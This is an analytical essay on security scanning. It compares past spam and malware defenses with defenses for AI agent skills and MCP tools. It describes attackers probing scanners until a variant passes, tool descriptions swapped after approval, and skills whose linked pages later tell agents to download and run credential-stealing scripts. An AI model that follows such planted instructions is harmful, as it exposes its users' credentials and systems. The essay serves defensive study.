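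Scan4You promised its customers that antivirus companies would receive no reports, but Trend Micro could see some of the site's checks. Scan4You also tested whether antivirus products blocked particular web addresses, and Trend Micro's product looked these up on the company's servers. In 2012, Trend Micro researchers noticed someone in Latvia checking addresses minutes before criminals used them in attacks. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that the company could often block new malicious domains before their first use.

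The company sells this kind of protection, so it has a reason to emphasize its success. Comparing file scans with address lookups is still useful. Scan4You could scan files on its own machines, where the company couldn't see the scans, but looking up an address on the company's server left a record there.

After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro expected its customers to move to a competitor, VirusCheckMate. Address checks from that site stayed flat in May and June 2017, and Trend Micro concluded that most customers had stopped using such services. But two months is a short period, and the data would not include criminals who tested files on their own computers. The fraud group Rove Digital had built a private testing system years earlier.

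### AVCheck

Some customers may also have gone to AVCheck, another testing site. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized it and three related sites on 27 May 2025. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, so closing Scan4You had not ended the demand for such services.

The related sites sold crypting, the use of software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* explains that criminals combined crypting with testing. They could give a file a new form, test it, and repeat both steps if an antivirus program still caught it. The Record cites court filings in which the FBI linked one of the crypting sites to at least 37 other investigations.

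Police also used the seizure to reach customers. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes a fake login page that warned people who tried to use AVCheck, and says the investigation had gathered evidence about the site's users. A testing service can therefore expose the customers who pay it for secrecy. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* reported the arrest of a 33-year-old Dutch man suspected of operating the site.

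### Testing on VirusTotal

Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal and see the verdicts of its many antivirus engines, which is what an attacker wants from a testing service. But VirusTotal stores every file, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* points out, and shares information with security companies, so an attacker who tests new malware there gives defenders a copy before release. Trend Micro says criminals generally avoid VirusTotal for this reason.

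Sharing submitted files can also harm honest users. A company that submits a suspicious document may reveal confidential information in it, so some people have a legitimate reason to want a private scan. An attacker who needs only a few hours may still submit a new file to a service that shares it if antivirus companies take several days to analyze it.

### Making probing more expensive

A vendor that keeps its detection rules secret forces attackers to learn about them through queries. This secrecy protects little if the product runs on the customer's computer. The engines Scan4You used had secret rules, but its operators could install the products and test as many files as they liked. Running the detector only on the vendor's server gives the vendor a record of each query, but customers must then send their files to the vendor and can't scan offline.

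The vendor can also return only "blocked" or "passed" instead of an exact score. An attacker who sees the score can measure a word's effect by adding it to a message once, while one who sees only the verdict usually needs several queries. But Lowd and Meek's attacker succeeded with only verdicts, so hiding the score only slows the attack. Hiding it also means that an honest publisher whose skill is rejected doesn't know what to change.

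Delaying each verdict slows an attacker who needs each result to choose the next query. With a one-hour delay, 9,000 consecutive queries would take more than a year. But a publisher with an urgent security fix would also have to wait, while users kept running the vulnerable version.

Limiting queries has a similar effect. At 100 queries a day, the median attacks in Lowd and Meek's experiment would take between 90 days and about seven years. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in one to 26 days, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. The limit would also obstruct legitimate research. Scanning the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' study at this rate would take almost two years, so a vendor would need to make exceptions for researchers and registries.

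A scanning service can also look for the probing itself. An attacker who changes a few words at a time produces a long series of similar submissions, which the service can detect by comparing each item with recent ones. But honest publishers may produce the same pattern when they try to clear a false positive, editing a sentence and resubmitting the skill until the warning disappears. An attacker can also use a language model to rewrite the entire text for each test, so that successive versions share few phrases.

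Frequent updates make an attacker's knowledge outdated. Lowd and Meek's retrained filters recovered from good-word attacks, and ClawHub's daily rescans can catch a skill that passed an earlier version of a scanner. But attackers can repeat their tests after each update. Trend Micro saw the same computers in Latvia checking addresses every day. Each update may also introduce new false positives, as a McAfee update did in 2010. And a later verdict doesn't undo what a malicious skill has already done.

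A detector could instead vary its verdicts at random, so that passing one test would not guarantee passing the next. An attacker can respond by testing each variant several times and releasing one that nearly always passes. Random verdicts can also flag harmless items, and this becomes more likely if a registry scans them repeatedly. If a harmless skill had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each daily scan, it would have about an even chance of being flagged within 69 days.

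### Probing a tool scanner

Scan4You's customers had to pay for their tests and trust the site's operators to keep them secret. Attackers can run an open-source scanner such as Cisco's privately and for free, and there is no testing service for police to seize.

A language-model judge makes each test more expensive, but perhaps not by much. Holzbauer and colleagues' language-model analysis cost about one cent per skill, so 9,000 tests would cost about $90. An attacker could also run a local model, such as the one Truong-Le and colleagues tested with Cisco's scanner. But a variant that passes the attacker's private tests may still be caught if the scanner's users rely on a different model.

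Lowd and Meek's proofs don't cover a language-model judge, because it is not linear and has no fixed list of word weights. There may be no comparable limit on the number of queries needed to find the smallest change that evades such a judge. But any version that evades it is enough for an attacker. Trail of Bits concluded from its June 2026 tests of skill scanners that an attacker can keep revising a malicious skill until it gets past a scanner that doesn't change.

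The wording must pass the scanner and also work on the agent. If one variant in 20 passes the scanner, and the agent follows one in five of those, an attacker needs to try about 100 variants on average to find one that does both. The attacker can run both the scanner and a copy of the agent in private and get an answer in minutes, whereas spammers had to send messages to real people to find out whether a padded advertisement still produced sales.

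Scanners that depend on a company's server give defenders a better chance of noticing these tests. For example, a long series of similar descriptions sent to Snyk would leave a record, as Scan4You's address checks did. Snyk would still have to distinguish an attacker from a developer repeatedly editing a tool.

To get ClawHub's actual verdict, a publisher has to submit the skill, which gives the registry its own record of the test, linked to an account and a time. If ClawHub later identifies a malicious skill, it can look for similar submissions from the same account or from others. Attackers can keep this record short by testing with public scanners first and submitting only the versions that pass. The record is therefore most useful if the registry runs checks that attackers can't reproduce elsewhere.

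Bare tool descriptions may leave no such record, because an MCP server can send them to clients without going through a registry. Passing the check also matters less if the attacker can change the content afterward. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports a demonstration in which the security company AIR did this with a skill's external instructions.

### Public or secret rules

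Publishing a scanner's rules lets honest developers check a tool before releasing it, find out which phrase or permission caused a warning, and correct the problem or explain why the scanner is wrong. Independent researchers can also examine the rules instead of inferring them from verdicts. After reviewing Cisco's skill scanner, Trail of Bits submitted changes that added stricter checks on file formats and extended the code analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript. With a proprietary scanner, outsiders can only report mistakes and wait for the company to act.

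Attackers can also read a scanner's rules when its source code is public. Trail of Bits built three of its four malicious test skills in less than an hour, and says that a quick read of the scanners' source code helped. But its skills also got past proprietary scanners, so keeping the code secret was not enough to stop them. These few tests by experienced researchers don't show how long secrecy would delay a less skilled attacker.

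Cryptographers usually publish their encryption methods because the security depends on a secret key, which users can replace if someone steals it. A detector has no equivalent key, so if its protection depends on attackers not knowing a rule, the vendor has to write another rule once they learn it. Lowd and Meek's experiment gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps: an attacker who didn't know the filter's weights needed thousands of queries to make up for that. Needing so many queries is a considerable obstacle if the vendor can limit them on its own server, but a small one if the attacker can run the detector offline.

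The value of secrecy also depends on the rule. ClawHub loses little by announcing that it rejects compiled programs, because an attacker who knows this still has to leave them out of the skill. The same is true of a ban on invisible characters. But an attacker who reads a list of suspicious phrases can give the same instruction in other words. A registry could therefore publish its restrictions on files and characters while keeping its phrase lists private on a server and changing them often. Developers whose tools triggered a hidden rule would then need someone at the registry to review their complaints.

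## Content that changes after it has passed the check

An attacker can avoid probing a scanner by submitting something harmless and changing it after approval. The verdict is correct when the scan runs, but the agent later receives different text. Programmers call this flaw "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If the user swaps the file in between, the program opens one it never checked. The usual fix is to open the file first and then check the open file, which nobody can swap.

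A mail filter or skill registry can rarely do the same. It inspects an item hours or months before anyone uses it, and the harmful part may be on someone else's server.

### Spam that moves the offer behind a link

Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would force spammers to cut their messages to little more than a friendly line and a web address. Such a message has few words for a filter to count. The sales pitch is on the linked page, and the spammer can leave that page blank until the message has reached its readers.

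In 2004 Jeff Chan started SURBL, a blocklist of domains that appear in the text of spam. Earlier blocklists listed the computers that sent spam, and spammers got around them by sending from thousands of hijacked home computers, but the messages still linked to the same few shops. A mail filter extracts the domain from each link and looks it up in SURBL without fetching the page, so the result doesn't depend on what the page contains at that moment. This only works if the filter can read the link and someone has already reported the domain. Spammers responded by registering new domains for each campaign and by using free hosting sites, which SURBL could not list without also blocking honest users.

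A spam filter could fetch a linked page, but the spammer's server can show the filter a harmless page and show everyone else the offer. Fetching the link can also confirm to the spammer that the recipient's email address works.

Mail services later began to check links when a reader clicks them. Microsoft's Safe Links can replace the links in an incoming message with links to Microsoft's own server, which checks the destination before it forwards the reader. This shortens the time between the check and the visit from hours or days to seconds. But the provider has to see every click, and the check still fails if the page's server recognizes the checker.

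Email providers also revise verdicts after delivery. When Microsoft learns that a delivered message is malicious, its "zero-hour auto purge" can move the message out of people's inboxes. This helps because many messages stay unread for hours, but it requires control of the mailbox. It doesn't protect someone who has already typed a password into the linked page.

### Malware that fetches its harmful part later

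A downloader is a small program that fetches another program and runs it. A file scanner checking the downloader finds only code that contacts a web address and runs what it receives, which legitimate installers also do. The attacker can replace the second program every few hours, or send it only to victims in one country, without changing the downloader.

Antivirus programs had an advantage over mail filters here because they run on the victim's computer and can scan the second program when it reaches the disk. Some attackers then kept the second program in memory as a script, without saving it as a file. With Windows 10, Microsoft added an interface through which programs that run scripts can pass each script to the antivirus product just before executing it. The product then examines the same text that the computer is about to run. This works only for programs that use the interface.

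Rescanning stored files catches malware that was unknown when they were first scanned. Some corporate products also record which computers hold which files, so if a file is later found to be malicious, the company can look up every copy by its hash instead of having to search for them.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

An MCP server can change its text without a link, because it sends its tool descriptions again whenever a client requests them. The protocol's first version let a server announce that its tool list had changed. A legitimate server might change its list to offer more tools once the user has logged in. In an April 2025 notification, Invariant Labs called the malicious version a "rug pull", in which the user approves a harmless description and the server later sends a poisoned one. Some clients asked for approval only when the user installed the server.

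The company soon demonstrated this with a server that offered a fact of the day. From its second launch onward, the server sent a different description, which made the agent misuse a trusted messaging tool.

Approval can also be tied to a tool's name instead of the content that was checked. In 2025 researchers at Check Point, a security company, found that the coding agent Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name in a configuration file. Someone who could edit that file could change the command behind the name, and Cursor would run the new command without further approval. Cursor's developers fixed this in July 2025 by requiring new approval after any change.

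### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026 the security company AIR described a skill that every scanner it tried had marked safe. The skill was for building a web page with Google's design tool Stitch, and it sent the agent to an outside address, controlled by AIR, for the setup instructions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation at first, and AIR replaced the page once many people had installed the skill. The new page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR.

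Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill's text. The skill told the agent to rely on the linked documentation, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that someone writing an honest skill for a new tool would write much the same. Only the link's address was wrong, and a reader who didn't know Google's real one could not have noticed. A better language-model judge would therefore not have solved the problem without information about who owned the domain.

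AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the emails its own script sent, and both The Hacker News and The Next Web caution that nobody has independently confirmed the number. AIR was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time, so it stood to benefit from a large number. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, repeats the figure without caveat in *Partnering with Air*.

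Other parts of the account have better support. Hoppe traced the skill on GitHub from the request to add it to a public collection, through the review, to the file itself, which was still there on 23 September 2026. This confirms that the collection accepted the skill, but not how many agents ran it. The Hacker News considers the method sound because the scanners AIR named judge only the files they receive, and others had already demonstrated the weakness with links.

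### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Criminals used a similar delay the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the repository and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copy under a similar name. The marketplace Skills.sh listed the first of the copied skills on 5 July 2026, when their text was still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker changed the installation instructions so that agents would fetch and run a program that stole passwords and login keys. Skills.sh and GitHub removed the listings on 2 August, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity.

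The changed instructions were in a secondary document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, so someone who reviewed only those would have found nothing wrong, even after 11 July. The data-stealing program was on the attacker's server, where the attacker could replace it at any time.

Skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installations for the whole family of skills. Zenity warns that this is not a count of people, since one user can install several of the skills, each more than once. The number of victims is unknown, but the program did collect credentials when Zenity ran the skills in isolation.

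The same attacker also published two infected packages on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python code. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, compared with 22 days for the skills. Part of the difference may be that many people and programs watch PyPI for new malware. The packages also contained the stealing code themselves, which made them easier to recognize than a skill that only told an agent where to get it. Both projects still recorded downloads until 26 July, so catching them did not end the danger at once.

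Removing a listing also leaves installed copies in place. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to delete the skills themselves. A mail provider can remove a delivered message from an inbox, but a marketplace that only distributes files can't delete them from its users' machines.

Infrequent scanning makes such a delay easy to exploit. Orca Security found that a prominent skill marketplace, which it did not name, scanned each skill when first listing it and again only when the skill became popular. Between scans, the skill's page kept showing the old, clean result. Orca published a harmless skill, changed it right after the first scan, and recorded installations by real users while the page still showed the clean result. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill. Orca sells security products and does not say how many users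 were affected, but the callbacks it received came from different machines and networks.

### What daily rescans catch

ClawHub rescans skills daily to find any that have become malicious, according to The Hacker News. Daily rescans could have shortened the Paperclip attack from 22 days to one, provided the scanner recognized the new instructions. But a popular skill can be installed many times in a day. When the Paperclip skills became malicious, six of them together showed 46,600 installations in 24 hours. At that rate, if the attacker had made the change halfway between two daily scans, about 23,000 installations would have followed before the next scan.

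Rescanning a skill whose files haven't changed helps only if it produces a new analysis. ClawHub normally reuses VirusTotal's earlier analysis, and OpenClaw doesn't say whether the daily rescan triggers a new one.

A rescan of the bundle also misses changes on a linked page. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an example on ClawHub in early 2026. A skill that gave financial advice fetched a list of about 60 products from a website its publisher controlled, then recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice every installed copy gave by editing the list. The skill was one of five harmful skills that Unit 42 found still available after ClawHub had begun scanning. OpenClaw deleted all five.

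A domain blocklist like SURBL, an old defense against spam, could have flagged the skill whatever the website served that day, because the site had appeared in earlier malicious campaigns. It would have missed AIR's domain, which had no record of abuse.

A scanner can also treat any outside source of instructions as a risk, without having to inspect its contents. In May 2026, Snyk gave a medium-risk warning to a skill that collects documentation from public websites and writes new skills from it (skills.sh, *skill-authoring* audit page, 2026). But many legitimate skills send agents to online documentation, so a marketplace that blocked every skill with this warning would lose a lot of useful ones.

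### Pinning what the user approved

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of the approved version and refusing any other. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its name, description and input schema. It then compares that hash with the hash of whatever the server sends later. If one character differs, the client withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the change. This works even for servers that no registry lists, because the client already receives everything it needs to compare.

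From its launch, Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan compared tool descriptions with pinned versions, but it did so when the user started a scan, so a server could change a description between scans. Pinning closes that gap only if the client itself makes the comparison before the text reaches the model.

Honest developers change their descriptions too, and each change interrupts a user with a request for review. If a user has 30 tools and each description changes four times a year, the client will make 120 requests a year, about one every three days. If one change in 1,000 is malicious, the user will see one roughly every eight years and will probably have stopped reading the requests long before then. Showing only the changed words would help, and so would having a company's security staff review each change once for all employees.

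The same approach is possible for skills if users can stay on one version. On the marketplace that Orca studied, they could not, because the update command replaced every installed skill at once and offered no way to review the changes. Staying on one version also delays security fixes, since someone must approve each fix before it is installed.

Pinning a tool's description also does not detect changes to the server's code. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to an outside address after fifteen harmless versions, which did not require any change to the tool's description.

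The next table compares pinning with daily rescans and with scanning all text just before it enters the model's context. This last option would be the counterpart of Microsoft's script interface.

| What changes after approval | Daily scan by a registry | Pinned version | Scan before text enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | Can catch it within a day | Blocks it | Can catch it |
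| A tool description | Misses it unless the registry queries the server | Blocks it | Can catch it |
| A page that a skill links to | Misses it unless the registry fetches the page | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The code on a tool's server | Misses it if the code runs elsewhere | Misses it | Misses it |

Authors could extend pinning to linked pages by copying the documentation into the skill, or by including a hash of the page so that the agent rejects any other version. Package managers already record hashes of the code they download. But documentation for a new product may change every week, and an agent that follows an old copy will make mistakes that the current page would have prevented.

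### Why agents may widen the gap

A spammer's linked page has to persuade a person, who may notice that the shop looks odd. An agent fetches pages as part of its normal work and may carry out their instructions within seconds. In AIR's demonstration, the user made no decisions after installing the skill. Sergey Lozhkin of the antivirus company Kaspersky says in TechCentral that scanning a skill once is not enough, because a skill can look entirely legitimate if it reads its harmful instructions from an outside source later.

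Content can become unsafe after it passes the check even if nobody set out to deceive the agent. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defense contractors. Many companies now publish documentation files for AI systems, and on 120 of the sites studied, about 2%, these files referred to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put up packages that reported back when a computer ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, made some of the installations.

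The companies had written those instructions in good faith, so a scanner looking for signs of an attacker would have found none. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth", and that their human supervisors don't question the documents either. The study shows that agents install such packages, but not how often, because agents that read a file but installed nothing sent no report. AIR later claimed to have found a similar weakness in 925 skills that relied on dead links. That figure comes from Sequoia's announcement of its investment, and no outside check supports it.

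The software that runs an agent can hold the text the agent has just fetched and scan that exact copy before the model receives it. Mail filters never had this opportunity, because a spammer's server can show one page to the filter and another to the reader. The scan would have to cover every route by which text arrives, including pages the agent downloads with a command instead of its browsing tool. It would also have to distinguish a malicious installation guide from a legitimate one, although both contain instructions to download and run a program.

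## Judging the source by reputation

A detector that judges content has to keep up with attackers who can change it at will. A defender can instead judge an item by its reputation, which is based on who published it, how long that source has been active and whether its earlier items proved harmful. A good history takes time to build, and anyone who adopts a new name to escape a bad one starts again with no history.

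### From addresses to domains

Mail operators judged messages by their source before they had filters that learned from the words in them. When one mail server connects to another, the receiver gets the sender's IP address, which identifies a computer on the internet. A spammer can't easily forge this address, because the receiver's replies have to reach the sending computer. Paul Vixie's shared blocklist of 1997 let mail servers look up the address and refuse a message without reading it.

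Many companies share the addresses of one mail service, so if one customer gets an address put on a blocklist, mail from the others can be blocked too. A company that moves to another service loses the good record it built at the old one. Spammers also got plenty of unlisted addresses from hijacked home computers.

A domain name such as ebay.com stays with its owner through such moves, so it is a better basis for tracking a sender's record. However, email's original design let senders put any domain in a message, so a spammer could have exploited another sender's good record by using its domain. Three standards now let receivers check whether a message's use of a domain is authorized.

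With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domains. SPF often fails for forwarded mail because the forwarding server isn't on the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which usually survives forwarding, the sender's server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key from the DNS. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

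SPF checks a return address that mail programs normally hide, and a DKIM signature can name any domain the signer controls. A spammer could therefore pass both checks with their own domain while the sender address shown to the reader was a bank's. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in that visible address to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can also ask receivers to reject messages that fail or put them in the spam folder.

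*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that 56.5% of 12 million domains had an SPF record. Some of those domains send no mail, and their records specify that nobody may send mail in their name.

A mistake in a domain's SPF record can harm the domain's owner. Word to the Wise describes a company that meant to authorize eight IP addresses but mistyped one number and authorized all 16,777,216 addresses that begin with 69. Spammers were using some of them, so spam in the company's name passed SPF. Gmail counted that spam against the company and began putting the company's legitimate mail in spam folders.

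### Spam that passes the checks

A spammer who registers a domain and sets up all three standards correctly will pass the checks, because the mail does come from that domain. *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment* includes a section for spammers. In its headings, Wong tells them to publish SPF records, buy their own domains, reuse expired ones and try to fool reputation services. eWeek argued that spammers who authenticate their mail help the defenders, since receivers can then keep a record of each spammer's domain.

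Early figures from Gmail show that authentication alone was weak evidence that a message was legitimate. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarizes a paper by Google's Bradley Taylor, which reported that Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate messages and about 40% of spam. At those rates, about 35% of authenticated messages would be spam if half of all mail was spam, and 68% would be if four in five messages were spam.

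Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) explains how Gmail judged a domain after authenticating it. Gmail gave each domain a score from 0% (all spam) to 100% (no spam), based on how its filter had classified the domain's earlier messages and how often users had corrected the filter. As a simplified example, if a domain had sent 10,000 messages, the filter might have delivered 9,700 of them to inboxes. If users then reported 300 of those as spam and moved 100 others out of the spam folder, the domain would have 9,500 good messages and a score of 95%.

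Most domains had reputation scores either below 5% or above 80%, according to Metro. Gmail could reject mail from the lowest group and deliver mail from the highest, so only mail from the domains in between needed a filter that examined the words. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's figure of 98.2% for eBay, which was high enough for Gmail to deliver eBay's mail automatically.

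The scores depended on user reports, and many users never reported anything. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, point out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies may enter the training data as legitimate mail. Google had to choose its training examples carefully to avoid this.

### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, since February 2024 anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, those limits are roughly 5 and 15 complaints. Google began enforcing the rules more strictly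 in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

Email authentication increased sharply. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports, from figures Google gave to Forbes, that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. Google had already required some form of authentication from all senders, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* attributes an earlier 75% drop in unauthenticated messages to that rule.

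These figures count unauthenticated mail, not spam. A spammer who set up SPF and DKIM to comply would have helped lower the count without sending less spam. The complaint limits address that problem more directly, but none of the published figures measure their effect separately. Valimail also sells email authentication, so it has a reason to present the rules as a success.

### Reputation for downloaded files

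Google used the same approach for downloaded programs. In *CAMP*, Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2013) describe a system in Chrome that judged Windows programs without examining their contents. They argue that attackers could get past content scanners by repackaging files and past blocklists by changing domains, and that no list of approved software could include every new harmless program.

Chrome first compared a download with lists of known malicious sites, trusted sites and trusted publishers. Checks on the user's computer settled about 70% of downloads. For the rest, Chrome sent Google the file's web address, hash and size, any signature, the server's IP address and the addresses of pages that led to the download, but not the file itself.

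Google's server counted the total downloads and the malicious downloads it had observed for each of many features, such as a site or an IP address. It also kept these counts for blocks of neighboring addresses, because attackers who change address often stay in the same block. A rule flagged a download if the malicious share was high enough and the total was large enough to be meaningful, and a single matching rule triggered a warning.

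Under another rule, the server returned "unknown" if Google had not analyzed the file, no trusted publisher had signed it, and few people had downloaded it or anything else from the same site. Chrome then warned the user and offered to delete the file.

This rule worked well against a fake antivirus campaign in early 2012. The attackers used more than 13,000 domains in about two weeks, half of them for less than seven minutes, and changed the program roughly every 10 minutes. Only one of 40 engines on VirusTotal detected a sample the researchers submitted. Such frequent changes would have defeated a signature, but they also kept the domains and files from acquiring a history. CAMP therefore returned "unknown" before Google had obtained any sample, and the warning stayed in place.

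Rajab and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 98.6% for CAMP, which is less impressive than it sounds because most downloads are harmless. If 2% were malicious, a system that approved everything would be 98% accurate. In June 2012, CAMP caught about 70% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the harmless files it judged. The false-positive rate was at most about 0.6% when the downloads that Chrome approved locally are included.

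Four antivirus engines scanned about 8,400 files that CAMP had flagged, and the best engine flagged only 25% of them. The comparison favored CAMP because it included only files CAMP had flagged. The engines also had no network access, so they couldn't use their own companies' reputation data.

### How a score spreads from machines to files

Symantec's Polonium judged files by the computers that had them. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011) used reports from 48 million machines on 903 million files. They expected harmless files to appear on many machines, and malware to appear on few, mostly poorly maintained ones. Symantec already used a secret formula to score each machine by how people used it.

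Polonium spreads these scores through the links between machines and files, a method called belief propagation. If *g* is the probability that a machine is "good", the machine contributes this value in favor of each of its files being good:

*m* = 0.501*g* + 0.499(1 − *g*)

Each machine that has the file contributes *m* in favor of the file being good and 1 − *m* in favor of it being bad. For each of these machines, Polonium multiplies the file's starting odds of being good by *m* / (1 − *m*). The numbers 0.501 and 0.499 are close together because one machine is only weak evidence about a file.

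Suppose someone writes a harmless program that only three people install. The program starts with even odds of being good. Two of the machines score 0.6, so each contributes 0.5002. The third scores 0.2, perhaps because it once had a virus, and contributes 0.4994. The combined probability that the program is good is 0.4998, just below a cutoff of 0.5, so Polonium would call it bad. The table shows what happens if the third machine scores 0.4 instead, or if the program is on 100 machines.

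| Where the program is installed | Last machine scores 0.2 | Last machine scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 machines, the others scoring 0.6 | 0.4998 (bad) | 0.5002 (good) |
| 100 machines, the others scoring 0.6 | 0.5192 (good) | 0.5196 (good) |

One inaccurate score reverses the verdict on the rare program but hardly affects the common one. The real system makes this harder for rare files by giving them lower starting odds. It also recalculates the machine scores from the new file scores, then repeats the process.

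After seven rounds, Polonium detected 87.1% of malicious files found on at least four machines, with a false-positive rate of 1%. For files on two or three machines, it detected only 48% in one round, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be usable. In a separate test on files that customers encountered, it raised the detection rate of Symantec's other methods by 10 percentage points.

Later Symantec research, *Guilt by Association*, judged files by the other files that often appeared alongside them. Its method labeled 79% of malicious files more than a week before existing methods did, with a reported false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

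### Newcomers and rare files

About 850 million of the files in Polonium's data, or 94%, appeared on only one machine. Some were malware that an attacker had altered for a single victim, and others were legitimate programs that Windows had modified during installation. Reputation can't separate these two groups, because neither has a history.

Rajab and colleagues believed that "unknown" was strong evidence of malware. Of the sites that served unknown files on one day, 74% no longer appeared in Chrome's requests the next day, and the researchers suspected that attackers had abandoned them. But a legitimate site with one download a week would usually disappear from the next day's requests too. The researchers also examined the most popular sites that their analysis later cleared, and found that almost all of them hosted dangerous downloads. This check is better evidence, but we can learn little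 from it about the least popular sites, where a small developer's program would probably be.

Mail providers have gentler ways to treat new senders. Word to the Wise explains that some limit how much mail a new sender can deliver while they find out whether it is a spammer. Others put some of the mail in the spam folder and check whether recipients move it out. This lets an honest sender earn a reputation, though some of its mail is delayed or lost in the meantime.

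### Fake identities and borrowed reputations

If new identities are easy to create, an attacker can make many and have them vouch for one another, which researchers call a Sybil attack. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed a system in which organizations share reports about mail senders. The system weights each organization's reports in proportion to its reputation, so a thousand new members add little. An attacker could still build up a few trusted members first.

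A percentage can also hide the scale of abuse. A sender with 10 spam messages out of 100 has the same score as one with 100,000 out of a million. After deploying their system, the RepuScore team found that changes in volume disguised senders' real reputations, and *Tracking Email Reputation for Authenticated Sender Identities* adds volume to the calculation.

Spammers also used other people's reputations. Taylor and colleagues report that as more providers adopted SPF and DKIM, spammers moved to well-known free mail services, whose messages were authenticated and came from respected domains. They created thousands of accounts automatically, with people solving the CAPTCHAs. A receiver couldn't block one of these services without losing mail from its honest users, so the service had to find the abusive accounts itself.

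An attacker who hijacks an account inherits its real history. In September 2025, an attacker used a phishing email to get into the account of a developer who maintained several very popular packages on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript code. The attacker then published malicious versions under the developer's name. Those versions would have looked trustworthy judging by the account's age and past behavior, so a registry needs to check for sudden changes, such as a login from a new device followed by releases of many packages.

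### Signing certificates

Software publishers can sign programs much as mail servers sign messages. A certificate authority, a company that operating systems trust, checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate for its key. Windows can then check who signed a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Rajab and colleagues found that most requests for malware were for unsigned files, so a trusted signature was useful evidence that a file was harmless.

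Attackers therefore wanted signatures. "Certified Malware", a 2017 paper by University of Maryland researchers, describes how attackers stole publishers' keys, obtained certificates by impersonating real companies, and exploited software that did not check signatures properly. Of the 325 signed malware samples in the study, 189 had valid signatures. The rest had malformed ones, but even a signature copied from another program could make some antivirus products miss a malicious file.

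The operators of the TamperedChef campaign obtained certificates through shell companies they had registered in the United States, without stealing anyone's identity. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, drawing on research by the security company Acronis, describes malicious applications that did edit PDFs or open manuals. They had Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority makes extra checks that the company legally exists, as these shell companies did. When an authority revoked one certificate, the operators got another through a different company.

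Revocation still forces such attackers to get a new company and pass the checks again. This can stop someone who hopes to earn a few dollars from each certificate, but not someone who expects thousands.

### What a registry can know about a publisher

A tool registry can collect similar evidence about publishers. The table lists signals the registry could show users and what an attacker would need to imitate each one.

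| Signal | What it establishes | How an attacker could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Someone opened the account long ago | Wait, or buy or steal an old account |
| Verified organization | The publisher controls a domain or company | Register a domain or a shell company |
| Number of installs | Computers downloaded the item this often | Download it repeatedly with a script |
| Number of versions | The publisher has released updates | Publish trivial updates |
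| Signed releases | The holder of a key approved this version | Create a new key, or steal one |

Install counts and version counts are the easiest to fake, and popularity is weak evidence of safety when people install a tool without understanding what it does. An attacker who wants an older account mainly has to wait. CAMP required 90 days without signs of malware before it added a site or publisher to its trusted list, whereas in early 2026 ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least one week old. Even 90 days may not deter an attacker who plans ahead, since preparing a hundred accounts is as easy as preparing one.

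A signature from a new key proves little, but one from a key the publisher has used for years is better evidence. An established key also lets users detect a release made by someone who has stolen the publisher's password but not the key. Like DKIM, a signature can't show that the publisher is honest.

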